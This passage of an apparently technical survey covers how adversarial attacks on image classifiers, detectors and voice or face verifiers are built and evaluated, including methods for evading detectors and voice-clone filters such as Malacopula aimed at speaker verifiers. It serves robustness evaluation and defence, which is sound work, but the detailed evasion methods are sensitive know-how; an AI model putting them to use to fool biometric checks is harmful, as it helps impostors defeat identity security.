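The attack success rate counts the inputs with $s(x') \ge \tau$. An attacker can't follow the gradient of that count, because each input's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. They need a smooth substitute that is always higher when the attack is closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues call such an objective consistent, and they found that many published evaluations used inconsistent ones. For a system with a single score, the natural choice is the signed distance to the threshold, $s(x') - \tau$.

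Changing the label is often much easier than crossing a strict threshold. In the verifier example, a recording that scores above 2 is more typical of the genuine speaker than of an impostor, but the threshold for a 0.1% false-accept rate is 3.09. An attack that stopped just above 2 would get 0.1% of impostors accepted, the same share as with no attack, while the attack that uses its whole budget gets 46% accepted.

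With several classes, the usual training loss can be a misleading guide to whether an attack succeeds, too. This loss, the cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. Suppose the network gives one altered image a 34% probability of being in the true class and 33% for each of two rivals, and gives another altered image 45% for the true class and 55% for a single rival. The loss is higher for the first image (1.08 against 0.80), but only the second is misclassified.

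The margin between classes avoids this problem. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, minimise

$$\max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

together with the size of the change. Here $t$ is the class the attacker wants, and $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, the network's raw output before it converts outputs to probabilities. The expression is negative once the target class leads, and it stops falling when the lead reaches $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$ the attack barely changes the label. At a strict operating point, $\kappa$ has to be large enough to clear the threshold.

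Logits work better than probabilities as an attack objective because probabilities near 0 or 1 barely change as the logits change. If the target class's logit is 10 below that of its only rival, its probability is about 0.005% and changes roughly 5,500 times more slowly than at 50%. Signed steps mostly remove the effect of this difference when there is one objective. When an attacker adds two objectives together, the difference can determine which one controls the step.

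### A classifier guarded by a detector

Many defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, which gives each input a score $g(x')$ for how much it resembles an attack. The system rejects the input if $g(x')$ exceeds a threshold that the operator sets from the permitted false-alarm rate. A successful attack must therefore make the classifier choose the wrong class while keeping $g(x')$ at or below the threshold.

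Bryniarski and colleagues show why PGD often fails when run on a weighted sum, $L + \lambda g$, where $L$ is now a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong class. Nobody knows the right $\lambda$ in advance, and it may change during the search. With a bad weight, the attack pushes one score far beyond what it needs while the other condition remains unmet, which they call perturbation waste.

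For example, suppose an image has two pixels, and let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to them, each limited to 10 brightness levels in either direction. The classifier makes the error the attacker wants when $2a + b$ is at least 15, and the detector raises an alarm when its score, $2a - b$, is above 1. Increasing $b$ therefore helps the attacker both cause the error and avoid the alarm, while increasing $a$ helps cause the error but raises the detector's score.

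The attack starts at $a = b = 0$ and takes signed steps of one level to minimise $-(2a+b) + \lambda(2a-b)$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, both pixels rise together until they reach 10. The classifier's score is then 30, twice the score needed for the attack, but the detector's score is 10 and the system rejects the image. If $\lambda$ is above 1, $a$ falls as $b$ rises, and the classifier never makes the error. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, $a$ stays at 0 and the classifier's score stops at 10. Solutions exist, such as $a = 4$ and $b = 8$, but no value of $\lambda$ takes the attack to one, even partway along its path.

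Bryniarski and colleagues propose two replacements for the weighted sum. Their selective update works on one condition at a time. It follows the classifier's gradient until the classifier makes the error, and follows the detector's gradient whenever the classifier is already wrong. In the example it succeeds in eight steps:

| Step | Works on | $a$ | $b$ | Classifier's score (needs 15) | Detector's score (at most 1) |
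|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 5 | classifier | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 6 | detector | 4 | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| 7 | classifier | 5 | 7 | 17 | 3 |
| 8 | detector | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0 |

Step 6 improved the detector's score but lost the classifier's error again. When the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, the selective attack can keep undoing its own progress. The orthogonal update prevents this by removing from each gradient the part that lies along the other. While the classifier is still right, the attack moves against

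$$\nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}\, \nabla g$$

For small steps, this leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. In the example, each step adds 0.8 to $a$ and 1.6 to $b$, so five steps lead straight to $a = 4$ and $b = 8$ while the detector's score stays at 0. The steps have to use the gradient's actual values, because using only their signs would raise both pixels by equal amounts again. A weighted sum with $\lambda = 0.6$ would have taken the same path if its steps also used the actual values. The orthogonal update in effect computes the right weight at every step, which is useful in a real network, where that weight keeps changing.

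### Success at a fixed false-alarm rate

A detector that rejects every input stops every attack, so an attack success rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Bryniarski and colleagues report SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the detector's threshold produces N% false alarms. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of attacks fool the classifier and the detector catches none of them, or that all attacks fool the classifier and the detector catches 6%.

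They used this measure to re-evaluate four detectors from leading security and machine-learning conferences:

- The honeypot defence plants weaknesses in the classifier during training, so that attacks drift towards them and produce a recognisable pattern of activations.
- Dense layer analysis trains a second classifier on the first one's activations.
- The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier's answer with that of a second network, which transforms the image first.
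- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels, using statistics developed to find hidden messages in images.

The next table gives the attack success rates for an informed attacker who can change each value by at most 0.01. All columns except the last use a 5% false alarm rate.

| Detector | Original evaluation | Orthogonal | Selective | Better attack at 50% false alarms |
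|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 93% |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% | 44.1% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 76.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | not run | 54% |

With the more common budget of 0.031, the better attack succeeded every time against all four detectors at a 5% false-alarm rate. As with the detector of Yun and colleagues, a stricter false-alarm limit could not have lowered any of these success rates. The attacks took a few minutes on a single graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and a few hours for larger images.

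Against dense layer analysis, a researcher who tried only the orthogonal update would have reported a success rate of 37%, less than half that of the simpler selective update, so the new attacks can also make a detector look stronger than it is. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method blindly. Their steganalysis result is less direct than the others because they rebuilt that detector, replacing its original ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network. The result shows that the pixel statistics are a poor basis for a detector, but the original ensemble might have been somewhat harder to fool.

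### Gradient masking

All these attacks can fail against a defence that distorts its gradients, even though adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined deliberately makes the classifier's score discontinuous. In each layer, the network keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are largest and make the score jump. The gradient gives only the slope between jumps, so it doesn't show an attacker where the next jump is. The defence's developers reported that 50% of images were still classified correctly under attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by estimating the slope over a wider area, using 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image at each step. The unusual activations made the network less robust than ordinary ones would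 have.

A differentiable substitute helps when one component of the system has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real component to calculate the score but replaces it with a similar smooth function to calculate the gradient. Rounding, for instance, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but it barely changes an image, so the attacker can ignore the rounding when calculating the gradient. Bryniarski and colleagues needed a smooth substitute for the steganalysis detector, which counts how often certain pixel differences occur. Tramèr and colleagues regard the technique as a last resort, because approximating the gradient adds another way for the attack to fail.

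If the system makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many of them:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[s_r(x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla s_{r_i}(x)$$

where $r$ stands for the random choices and $s_r$ for the score they produce. One defence blends each input with random other images and averages the network's predictions. Its developers reported 57% accuracy under attack. With averaged gradients the figure fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of a baseline model.

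An attacker can also work without the network's gradient. If the system returns its score, they can estimate the gradient by comparing the scores of nearby inputs. If it returns only a decision, they can start with an image that is already misclassified and move it towards the original image, keeping each move that preserves the error. These attacks use many queries, but Tramèr and colleagues note that they can perform as well as gradient attacks if they run until they stop improving. Attacks made on a separately trained network and then tried on the target are a weaker test of robustness. Even the best of them typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claim of less than about 50% robustness.

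Some results are enough on their own to show masking. One paper reported that its defence kept nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel value by 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same uniform grey, which would reduce any classifier to guessing, so the reported accuracy must reflect a failure of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy at the usual budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to 5%. An attack that sometimes fails with no limit on the change is equally suspicious. Tramèr and colleagues recognised a faulty evaluation of a detector for speech recognition from this sign, and a corrected attack then fooled the detector every time with small changes.

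### Ten detectors and thirteen defences

Two re-evaluations, now several years old, showed how often such mistakes occur. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against an attacker who did not know that a detector existed, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its type and training method but had to train a copy on different data. Even when the attacker did not know about the detector, six of the ten did much worse than their developers had believed. When the attacker knew everything, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

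One of the detectors relied on a difference between real handwritten digits and adversarial versions of them in certain statistical components of the image. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the blank borders of the images, where real digits have zeros and the attacks had left small changes. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

Another detector switched off random parts of the network several times and measured how much the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed because it combined the classifier and the detector in a single function built from probabilities, whose scale varied too much for gradient descent. They then succeeded by drawing several fixed random versions of the network and minimising the average loss over all of them. A researcher who had stopped after the first attack would have reported a strong detector. Even so, this was the only one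 of the ten detectors that they did not consider completely broken, because fooling it took noticeably larger changes to the input.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack by their own developers, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and found a stronger attack on every one, using only known techniques. Against these attacks, some defences kept about as much robustness as a standard model trained on adversarial examples. Twelve of the thirteen development teams replied and confirmed the results.

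Many of the failures were mundane. One defence trained several networks to make different predictions from each other, and its developers attacked it with ten steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original, 10 steps | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts on each image | 7% |
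| A different attack on the remaining images | 0% |

The other attacks the developers had tried were all close relatives of PGD and shared its settings. In another case, the defence had a separate detector for each class. The developers' attack tried to fool all of them at once, which again wasted perturbation, because only the detector for the predicted class mattered. Attacking that detector alone, for each possible wrong class in turn, cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

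Automated tools help only partly. AutoAttack is the standard collection of attacks that Yun and colleagues used. It had been tried on four of the thirteen defences, and it only partly succeeded on two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also cannot be applied directly to detectors.

### Planting an adversarial example

An attack can fail because the classifier is robust or because the attack is weak. The binarisation test, introduced in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes the two by running the attack on a modified classifier known to be vulnerable.

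For each test image, the evaluator keeps all layers of the network except the last. They generate slightly altered copies of the image, some well inside the budget and others exactly on its edge, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups. The new classifier puts the original image in the first group and the edge copies in the second, so every edge copy is an adversarial example within the budget. The evaluator then runs the original attack on the new classifier. The attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of images.

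The evaluator also runs a random search with about as many tries as the attack. If random search does nearly as well, the test was too easy to measure the attack's strength.

When a system includes a detector, an attack has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the evaluator plants only examples that the detector accepts. A weak attack that ignores the detector could still pass this version, because the detector might rarely flag anything in the new task. In the inverted version, the evaluator therefore plants examples that the detector flags, and the attack has to find those.

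Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed. In one, the attack found a planted example only 4% of the time because a programming error let part of the network change its behaviour during the attack. After they corrected the error and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed with a perfect score, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60% to about 1%. In another, the developers' attack ignored the detector. An attack that imitated the internal activations of an ordinary image scored 99% on the test and cut the system's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

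The test can be wrong in both directions. Two flawed evaluations passed it. In one, the attack worked properly but the developers had given it the wrong labels, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Four attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defences they targeted, including the attack by Bryniarski and colleagues on the honeypot defence. A stronger attack on that defence may exist, but it could not do better at a 5% false-alarm rate.

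Three attacks on the same defence gave estimates of its accuracy of 32%, 8% and 0.7%. Researchers then made the test harder for these attacks by moving the boundary of the modified classifier closer to the planted examples, so that a smaller part of the budget counted as a success. The two weaker attacks found fewer of the planted examples, while the strongest still found one every time. A strict limit on false accepts similarly shrinks the region that an attack must reach, so an attack that is adequate at a lenient threshold may be too weak to test a strict one.

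### What recent detector papers test

Developers of detectors now routinely attack their own scores, as Yun and colleagues did in 2025. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) goes further in some respects. Its detector is a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier and is trained on adversarial examples designed to fool both networks. The system rejects an image if the second network assigns too little probability to the classifier's answer. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attack this detector and four simpler ones, targeting each detector's own score, and report detection rates at 1% as well as 5% false alarms. The results below are for CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (larger photographs).

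| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Budget of 8/255 per pixel value** | | | |
| AUC | 79% | 81% | 80% |
| Attacks accepted at about 5% false alarms | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Attacks detected at 1% false alarms | 22% | 25% | 29% |
| **Budget on Euclidean distance** | | | |
| Attacks accepted at about 5% false alarms | 96% | 95% | 38% |
| Attacks detected at 1% false alarms | 1.4% | 1.6% | 47% |

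The four simpler detectors accepted between 97% and 100% of attacks under the first budget, so the new detector is an improvement. Almost all of the improvement comes from training on attacks against the detector itself. Without that step, the share of accepted attacks on CIFAR-10 rose from 54% to 99.8%. But the detector still misses 71% to 78% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, and on two of the three data sets it offers almost no protection when the attacker's budget has a different shape from the one used in training. These percentages count only attacks that had already fooled the classifier, which makes little difference here because at least 96% of attempts did.

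The accepted shares are probably too low. Vashagh and Razavi-Far got nearly identical results from three attacks under the first budget, but two are versions of PGD and the third finishes with PGD, so their agreement is weak evidence that no better attack exists. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report no selective or orthogonal updates and no binarisation test. Either would take little effort to add, and the test would show whether the attacks were strong enough to support the claim.

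### The objection to full knowledge

Miller and colleagues, who doubted in their 2019 review that an attacker would know about a separate detector, also object to this way of testing because an attacker can't succeed just by making larger changes to an image. Larger changes are more likely to fool the classifier, but they are also easier to detect. For a standard attack on their own detector, the share of images that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection peaked at about 13% and then fell as the changes grew.

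An earlier paper from the same group, *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017), also tested an informed attacker. Its detector models the activations of ordinary images and looks for images that are too unusual for the class the network chose and too typical of another class. On CIFAR-10, at most about 25% of the informed attacks defeated the whole system with the threshold at 14% false alarms. An attacker who ignored the detector succeeded 19% of the time at 12% false alarms. The researchers concluded that the attack is not easy even with full knowledge.

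That conclusion depends on their attack, which later work gives good reason to distrust. The attack minimised the size of the change plus a multiple of the two losses, with equal weight on the classifier and the detector. This kind of weighted sum wastes the budget. The attack also changed one pixel value at a time and kept a change only if the total fell, so it could get stuck where several pixels had to change together to make progress. Neither Bryniarski and colleagues nor Tramèr and colleagues tested this detector, so it is unknown how often a better attack would succeed against it. Against the four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues did test, attack success rose from a reported 2% to 13% to between 83% and 100%. The 25% figure is best read as a minimum, and it was measured at a false-alarm rate well above what most operators could tolerate.

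Stronger attacks are easier to detect when the attacker ignores the detector. PGD keeps raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer until it is abnormally high, which a detector can flag. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop so close to the boundary between classes that a little random noise changes the answer. One of the thirteen defences examined by Tramèr and colleagues checked for both signs, and its developers reported that it detected 71% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues evaded it by choosing an ordinary image of another class and altering the attacked image until its logits matched those of the ordinary image. The detection rate fell to between 10% and 17%, and to zero once they also averaged over the defence's random noise.

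A larger budget can't reduce an informed attacker's best achievable success rate, because every small change is still available. If measured success rises and then falls as the budget grows, the fall therefore reflects the particular attack, not the detector's security. In re-evaluations by Bryniarski and colleagues at 50% false alarms, tripling the budget raised the best success rate from 44% to 87% for dense layer analysis and from 77% to 98% for sensitivity inconsistency. For the honeypot defence, the rate slipped from 93% to 92%, so the attack cannot have been optimal. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the four simpler detectors directly on CIFAR-10, the AUCs were between 0.6% and 3%, meaning that the detectors almost always rated attacked images as more normal than real photographs.

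Miller and colleagues are right that a requirement that detectors withstand informed attackers is incomplete without a false-alarm rate, and SR@N specifies one. Their argument about computing time is weaker. Miller, Wang and Kesidis point out that a standard attack took 0.72 seconds per image, several hundred times as long as detecting the attack, but that is still a very short time.

It is less clear how much keeping the detector secret helps. Carlini and Wagner's third attacker, who had to train a copy on different data, still defeated several of the detectors, in one case with changes no larger than the fully informed attacker needed. Miller and colleagues trained a substitute for a classifier of 100 types of image by querying it. When they attacked the substitute, 56% of the attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class also worked on the original, compared with over 80% of those that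 aimed for any wrong class. An impostor who has to pass as one specific person needs the first kind of attack, which is harder. Secrecy does seem to reduce the success rate of such attacks, but 56% is still far above any strict limit.

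## How spoofing attacks are evaluated in voice and face verification

The attacks on image classifiers slightly change an ordinary picture, but people who attack a voice or face verifier more often imitate the right person with a cloned voice, a replayed recording, a printed photograph or a mask. Evaluators therefore run three kinds of trial, which are spoofing trials, zero-effort impostor trials, and genuine trials, in which the right person presents their own voice or face.

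A verifier can falsely accept ordinary impostors and spoofed samples at very different rates. The verifier in the earlier example accepts 0.1% of impostors at a threshold of 3.09. If an attacker clones a voice so well that the clone's scores match the speaker's, the verifier accepts 82% of the clones, the same rate as for the speaker, and no threshold can separate the two. The verifier measures how alike two voices are, and these voices are alike, so the system needs other evidence to catch the clone, such as traces of the software that synthesised it. A spoofing detector looks for this evidence.

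A false-accept rate that pools impostors and clones depends on how many of each are in the test set. The example verifier's pooled rate is 41% with 1,000 impostors and 1,000 clones, but 0.9% with 1,000 impostors and ten clones. Partly for this reason, Shim and colleagues strongly discourage a pooled equal error rate that the organisers of a 2022 challenge introduced.

### The ISO/IEC 30107-3 measures

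ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing biometric systems against fakes. Its second edition replaced the 2017 edition in 2023. The standard covers presentation attacks, in which the attacker shows or plays something to the system's camera or microphone, but not attacks that bypass the sensor by feeding a synthetic recording directly into the software.

| Measure | What it tests | What it counts |
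|---|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | the spoofing detector | fakes of one type that the detector takes for genuine |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | the spoofing detector | honest presentations that the detector takes for fakes |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | the whole verification system | fakes of one type that the system accepts as the right person |

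The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that a spoofing detector passes as bona fide, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of bona fide presentations that it flags as attacks. A bona fide presentation can come from anyone, so the detector makes no error when it passes a zero-effort impostor, who speaks in their own voice. The verifier is meant to reject that impostor. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impersonation attacks that the full system accepts, with detector and verifier combined. It can be much lower than APCER because a mask that gets past the detector may not look enough like the target to get past the verifier. The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3 called this rate the impostor attack presentation match rate, so older test reports use the abbreviation IAPMR.

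The standard requires a separate APCER for each type of fake, which it calls a species of attack instrument. If $N_s$ is the number of attacks of type $s$ and $A_s$ is the number that the detector passes, then

$$\text{APCER}_s = \frac{A_s}{N_s}, \qquad \text{APCER} = \max_s \text{APCER}_s$$

where the maximum runs over all types that demand a comparable level of skill and resources. Suppose a laboratory attacks a face verifier 100 times each with printed photographs, videos on a screen and silicone masks, and the detector passes none of the photographs, one video and 20 masks. The average is 7%, but the APCER is 20%. If the laboratory added 700 more photographs, the average would fall to 2.1% and the APCER would stay at 20%. The maximum is the right summary for security, because an attacker who learns that masks work will not bother with photographs.

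Certification schemes use these measures. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies biometric components for phones and computers, applies its limit on accepted attacks to each type of fake separately, so a vendor can't offset a weakness against masks with a good result on photographs. A certificate still covers only the types that the laboratory tried. The minimum of 299 error-free trials for a 1% limit also applies to each type separately, and 299 presentations of the same mask are not independent trials.

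### The tandem cost

Most voice systems that resist spoofing run a verifier and a spoofing detector and accept a recording only if both accept it. Researchers designed the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) for this arrangement. Let $m_v$ and $m_d$ be the shares of genuine trials that the verifier and the detector reject, $f_v$ the share of zero-effort impostors that the verifier accepts, and $s_v$ and $s_d$ the shares of spoofing attacks that each accepts. If the two components make their errors independently, the combined system has the error rates

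$$P_{\text{miss}} = 1-(1-m_v)(1-m_d), \qquad P_{\text{fa,non}} = f_v(1-m_d), \qquad P_{\text{fa,spf}} = s_v s_d$$

for rejected genuine speakers, accepted impostors and accepted spoofs. For example, suppose the verifier rejects 3% of genuine speakers and accepts 0.1% of impostors and 90% of cloned voices, while the detector rejects 2% of real speech and accepts 2% of clones. The combined system rejects 5% of genuine speakers and accepts 0.1% of impostors and 1.8% of clones. If an attacker finds a kind of clone that the detector always passes, the last figure rises to 90% and the other two stay the same.

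The t-DCF is a sum of the three rates, each multiplied by the penalty for that error and by how often the operator expects that kind of trial. It needs separate scores from the verifier and the detector, so it can't be used on some newer systems that produce only one. It also assumes that the verifier and the detector err independently, which an attacker can undermine. If half of all attacks fool the verifier and a tenth fool the detector, independence gives a combined success rate of 5%, but the true rate could be anything from 0 to 10%. An attacker who optimises against both at once will push the rate towards 10%.

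### The architecture-agnostic cost

To compare systems of any design, Shim and colleagues propose the architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF). It requires only that the system give each trial one score and compare it with one threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{a-DCF}(\tau) = C_{\text{miss}}\,\pi_{\text{tar}}\,P_{\text{miss}}(\tau) + C_{\text{fa,non}}\,\pi_{\text{non}}\,P_{\text{fa,non}}(\tau) + C_{\text{fa,spf}}\,\pi_{\text{spf}}\,P_{\text{fa,spf}}(\tau)$$

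Each $C$ is the cost of one error. The priors $\pi_{\text{tar}}$, $\pi_{\text{non}}$ and $\pi_{\text{spf}}$ are the shares of genuine, impostor and spoofing trials that the operator expects in use. They add up to 1 and do not depend on the proportions in the test set.

The total is hard to interpret on its own, so Shim and colleagues divide it by the cost of the better of two trivial systems, one that rejects everybody and one that accepts everybody:

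$$\text{a-DCF}_{\text{norm}}(\tau) = \frac{\text{a-DCF}(\tau)}{\min(R,\,A)}$$

Here $R = \pi_{\text{tar}}\,C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of rejecting everybody, and $A = \pi_{\text{spf}}\,C_{\text{fa,spf}} + \pi_{\text{non}}\,C_{\text{fa,non}}$ is the cost of accepting everybody. A normalised cost of 1 means the system is no more useful than a trivial one.

Suppose that an operator expects 90% genuine speakers, 5% zero-effort impostors and 5% spoofing attacks, and sets the cost of a miss at 1 and of either false accept at 10. Rejecting everybody would cost 0.90 and accepting everybody would cost 1.00, so the divisor is 0.90. For the system above, with its spoof accepts rounded to 2%, the calculation is:

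| | Cost × prior | Detector works | Detector fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine speakers rejected | 0.90 | 5%, adds 0.0450 | 5%, adds 0.0450 |
| Impostors accepted | 0.50 | 0.1%, adds 0.0005 | 0.1%, adds 0.0005 |
| Spoofs accepted | 0.50 | 2%, adds 0.0100 | 90%, adds 0.4500 |
| Total | | 0.0555 | 0.4955 |
| Normalised cost | | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The normalised cost rises from 0.06 to 0.55, while an evaluation without spoofing trials would report no change at all.

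With these weights, however, cutting accepted impostors from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the normalised a-DCF by only 0.0005. Reducing the miss rate, the share of genuine speakers rejected, by one percentage point lowers it as much as reducing the share of spoofs accepted by 1.8 points. False accepts have about half the weight of misses here, whereas NIST's cost function gives them 99 or 199 times the weight. An operator who wants to hold false accepts to 0.1% should either assign them much higher costs or report the miss rate at that limit.

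The choice of priors can also reverse a ranking. Shim and colleagues compared two systems on recordings from a 2019 challenge. S1 had equal error rates of 1.82% against impostors and 0.58% against spoofs, while S2 had rates of 1.27% and 1.23%. With priors of 5% for spoofs and 1% for impostors, S1 had the lower detection cost, measured by the a-DCF (0.022 against 0.027). With priors of 1% for each, S2 had the lower cost (0.042 against 0.058). Which system is better depends on the priors, which the a-DCF makes explicit.

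Extreme priors can produce a useless system. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification*, trained systems directly on a smooth version of the a-DCF, in which each trial's contribution changes gradually near the threshold. With priors under which half of all trials were spoofs and none were ordinary impostors, the resulting system had an equal error rate of 49% between genuine speakers and impostors, so it could barely tell them apart. With priors that left out spoofs instead, the rate was 7.5%.

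### Minimum and actual cost

Papers report the cost at two different thresholds. The minimum cost uses the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the test data, which an evaluator can find only by knowing which trials were attacks. The actual cost uses a threshold fixed beforehand. The minimum shows how well the scores separate the classes, while the actual cost also includes the loss from a badly placed threshold. The normalised minimum can't exceed 1, because an evaluator can always choose a threshold that accepts or rejects everybody, but the normalised actual cost can.

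If a spoofing detector's scores are true log-likelihood ratios, the best threshold can be calculated from the costs and priors without a search. With a cost of 1 for rejecting real speech, a cost of 10 for accepting a spoof, and spoofs in 5% of trials, rejecting real speech has a weight of $\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 1.9$ relative to accepting a spoof. The detector should then accept every recording with a log-likelihood ratio above $-\log 1.9$, or $-0.64$. Developers can rescale scores to approximate log-likelihood ratios without changing their order, which leaves the minimum cost unchanged but can greatly reduce the actual cost.

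### Attacks optimised against a verifier or a detector

Most spoofing attacks in these tests use technology built for other purposes. Das and colleagues note that developers design speech synthesisers to sound good to human listeners, and that the synthesisers fool verifiers as a side effect. Gradient attacks instead optimise the verifier's score directly.

*Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples* (Kreuk, Adi and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a neural network that turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice. The network scores how similar the test recording's embedding is to the average embedding of the known speaker's recordings. The attack changed the test recording's acoustic features, which describe its frequency content over time, by a single step along the sign of the gradient. Kreuk and colleagues trained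 networks on two speech collections, YOHO and NTIMIT, with two kinds of features for each.

| Data and features | False accepts before the attack | False accepts after |
|---|---|---|
| YOHO, mel spectrum | 1.46% | 69.76% |
| YOHO, cepstral coefficients | 4.88% | 94.63% |
| NTIMIT, mel spectrum | 10.98% | 79.19% |
| NTIMIT, cepstral coefficients | 1.73% | 82.08% |

A low false-accept rate before the attack gave little protection against it. Eight listeners per pair tried to tell altered recordings from unaltered ones and were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The attack used only one step, which is weak by current standards, so an attacker who used more steps would probably do better within the same perturbation budget.

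The verifiers weren't very accurate, though. The one whose false-accept rate rose from 4.88% to 94.63% had an accuracy of 87.5% before the attack. As about half the trials were genuine, it must have rejected roughly a fifth of genuine speakers. The figures in the table also come from an attacker who could alter the features directly inside the system. In another test, Kreuk and colleagues used a verifier with different features to create the attack, converted the altered features back into sound and tested the audio on the first verifier. Its false-accept rate was 46%. Converting unaltered features into sound and back raised the rate to 16%, so the attack added 30 percentage points.

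Spoofing detectors are also vulnerable to attackers who know the model. In *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) used PGD to attack three detectors modelled on strong entries to the 2019 challenge, limiting how much each value of a recording's log power spectrum could change. The table gives the detectors' equal error rates.

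| Budget | Large network | Small network of the same type | Small network of another type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.9% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| 0.1 | 6.3% | 17.4% | 13.9% |
| 1 | 54.4% | 73.6% | 62.7% |
| 5 | 93.1% | 89.8% | 87.2% |

A rate above 50% means that the detector scores attacks as more genuine than real speech. At a budget of 5, a single gradient step raised the rates only to between 48% and 52%, so an evaluation limited to one step would have badly underestimated the attack. In a listening test at this budget, five people could not tell the altered recordings from the originals. Attacks made on one network also worked on the others, especially when they were made on the large network and used against a smaller one of the same type.

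These attacks must compute a new perturbation for every recording. Malafide, a 2023 attack on spoofing detectors, instead uses a single filter for all recordings made with a given speech synthesiser. The attacker optimises a short list of filter coefficients in advance and can apply the filter to speech of any length in real time, for instance during a telephone call.

Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *Malacopula*, extended the idea to attacks on verifiers. Malafide is linear, so it can strengthen, weaken or delay the frequencies already in a recording but can't add new ones. Malacopula also filters powers of the waveform, which adds new frequencies (squaring a pure tone, for example, produces one at twice the frequency). If $\mathbf{x}$ is the cloned recording, its filtered version is

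$$m(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{x}^k * (\mathbf{w} \odot \mathbf{c}_k)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^k$ is the waveform with every sample raised to the power $k$, $*$ stands for filtering, $\mathbf{c}_k$ holds the filter coefficients, and $\mathbf{w}$ tapers them towards the ends. The attacker optimises the coefficients to bring the embedding of $m(\mathbf{x})$ as close as possible to that of the target speaker. Each combination of speaker and synthesiser needs its own filter. With five powers and 257 coefficients for each, a filter has 1,285 coefficients.

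Todisco and colleagues optimised the filters on one verifier, chose the best with a second and tested them on a third. All three verifiers became more vulnerable, especially the one used for optimisation. But the filtered speech sounded worse, with automatic quality ratings falling from a typical 3–4 to 1–2. AASIST, a widely used spoofing detector, also detected the filtered clones more easily than the unfiltered ones for almost all of the 13 underlying attacks.

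That result is weak evidence about an informed attacker, because the filters were optimised only to fool verifiers. An attacker who knew about AASIST would optimise them to fool it too. Todisco and colleagues also caution that the distortion resembles background or channel noise, while their test recordings were clean. The distortion might be harder to detect on a noisy telephone line.

### ASVspoof 5

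The main public test of these systems is ASVspoof, a series of challenges that began in 2015. For the fifth edition, described by Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, the organisers replaced studio recordings of about 100 people with audiobook recordings of 1,922 people, made on many different devices. They also wanted attacks that could fool spoofing detectors as well as verifiers, so they produced them in stages:

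1. One group of contributors built speech synthesisers, and the organisers used the output to train surrogate verifiers and detectors.
2. Another group cloned voices, tried the clones on the surrogates and tuned their own systems accordingly.
3. The tuned systems cloned a new set of speakers for the development and evaluation data.

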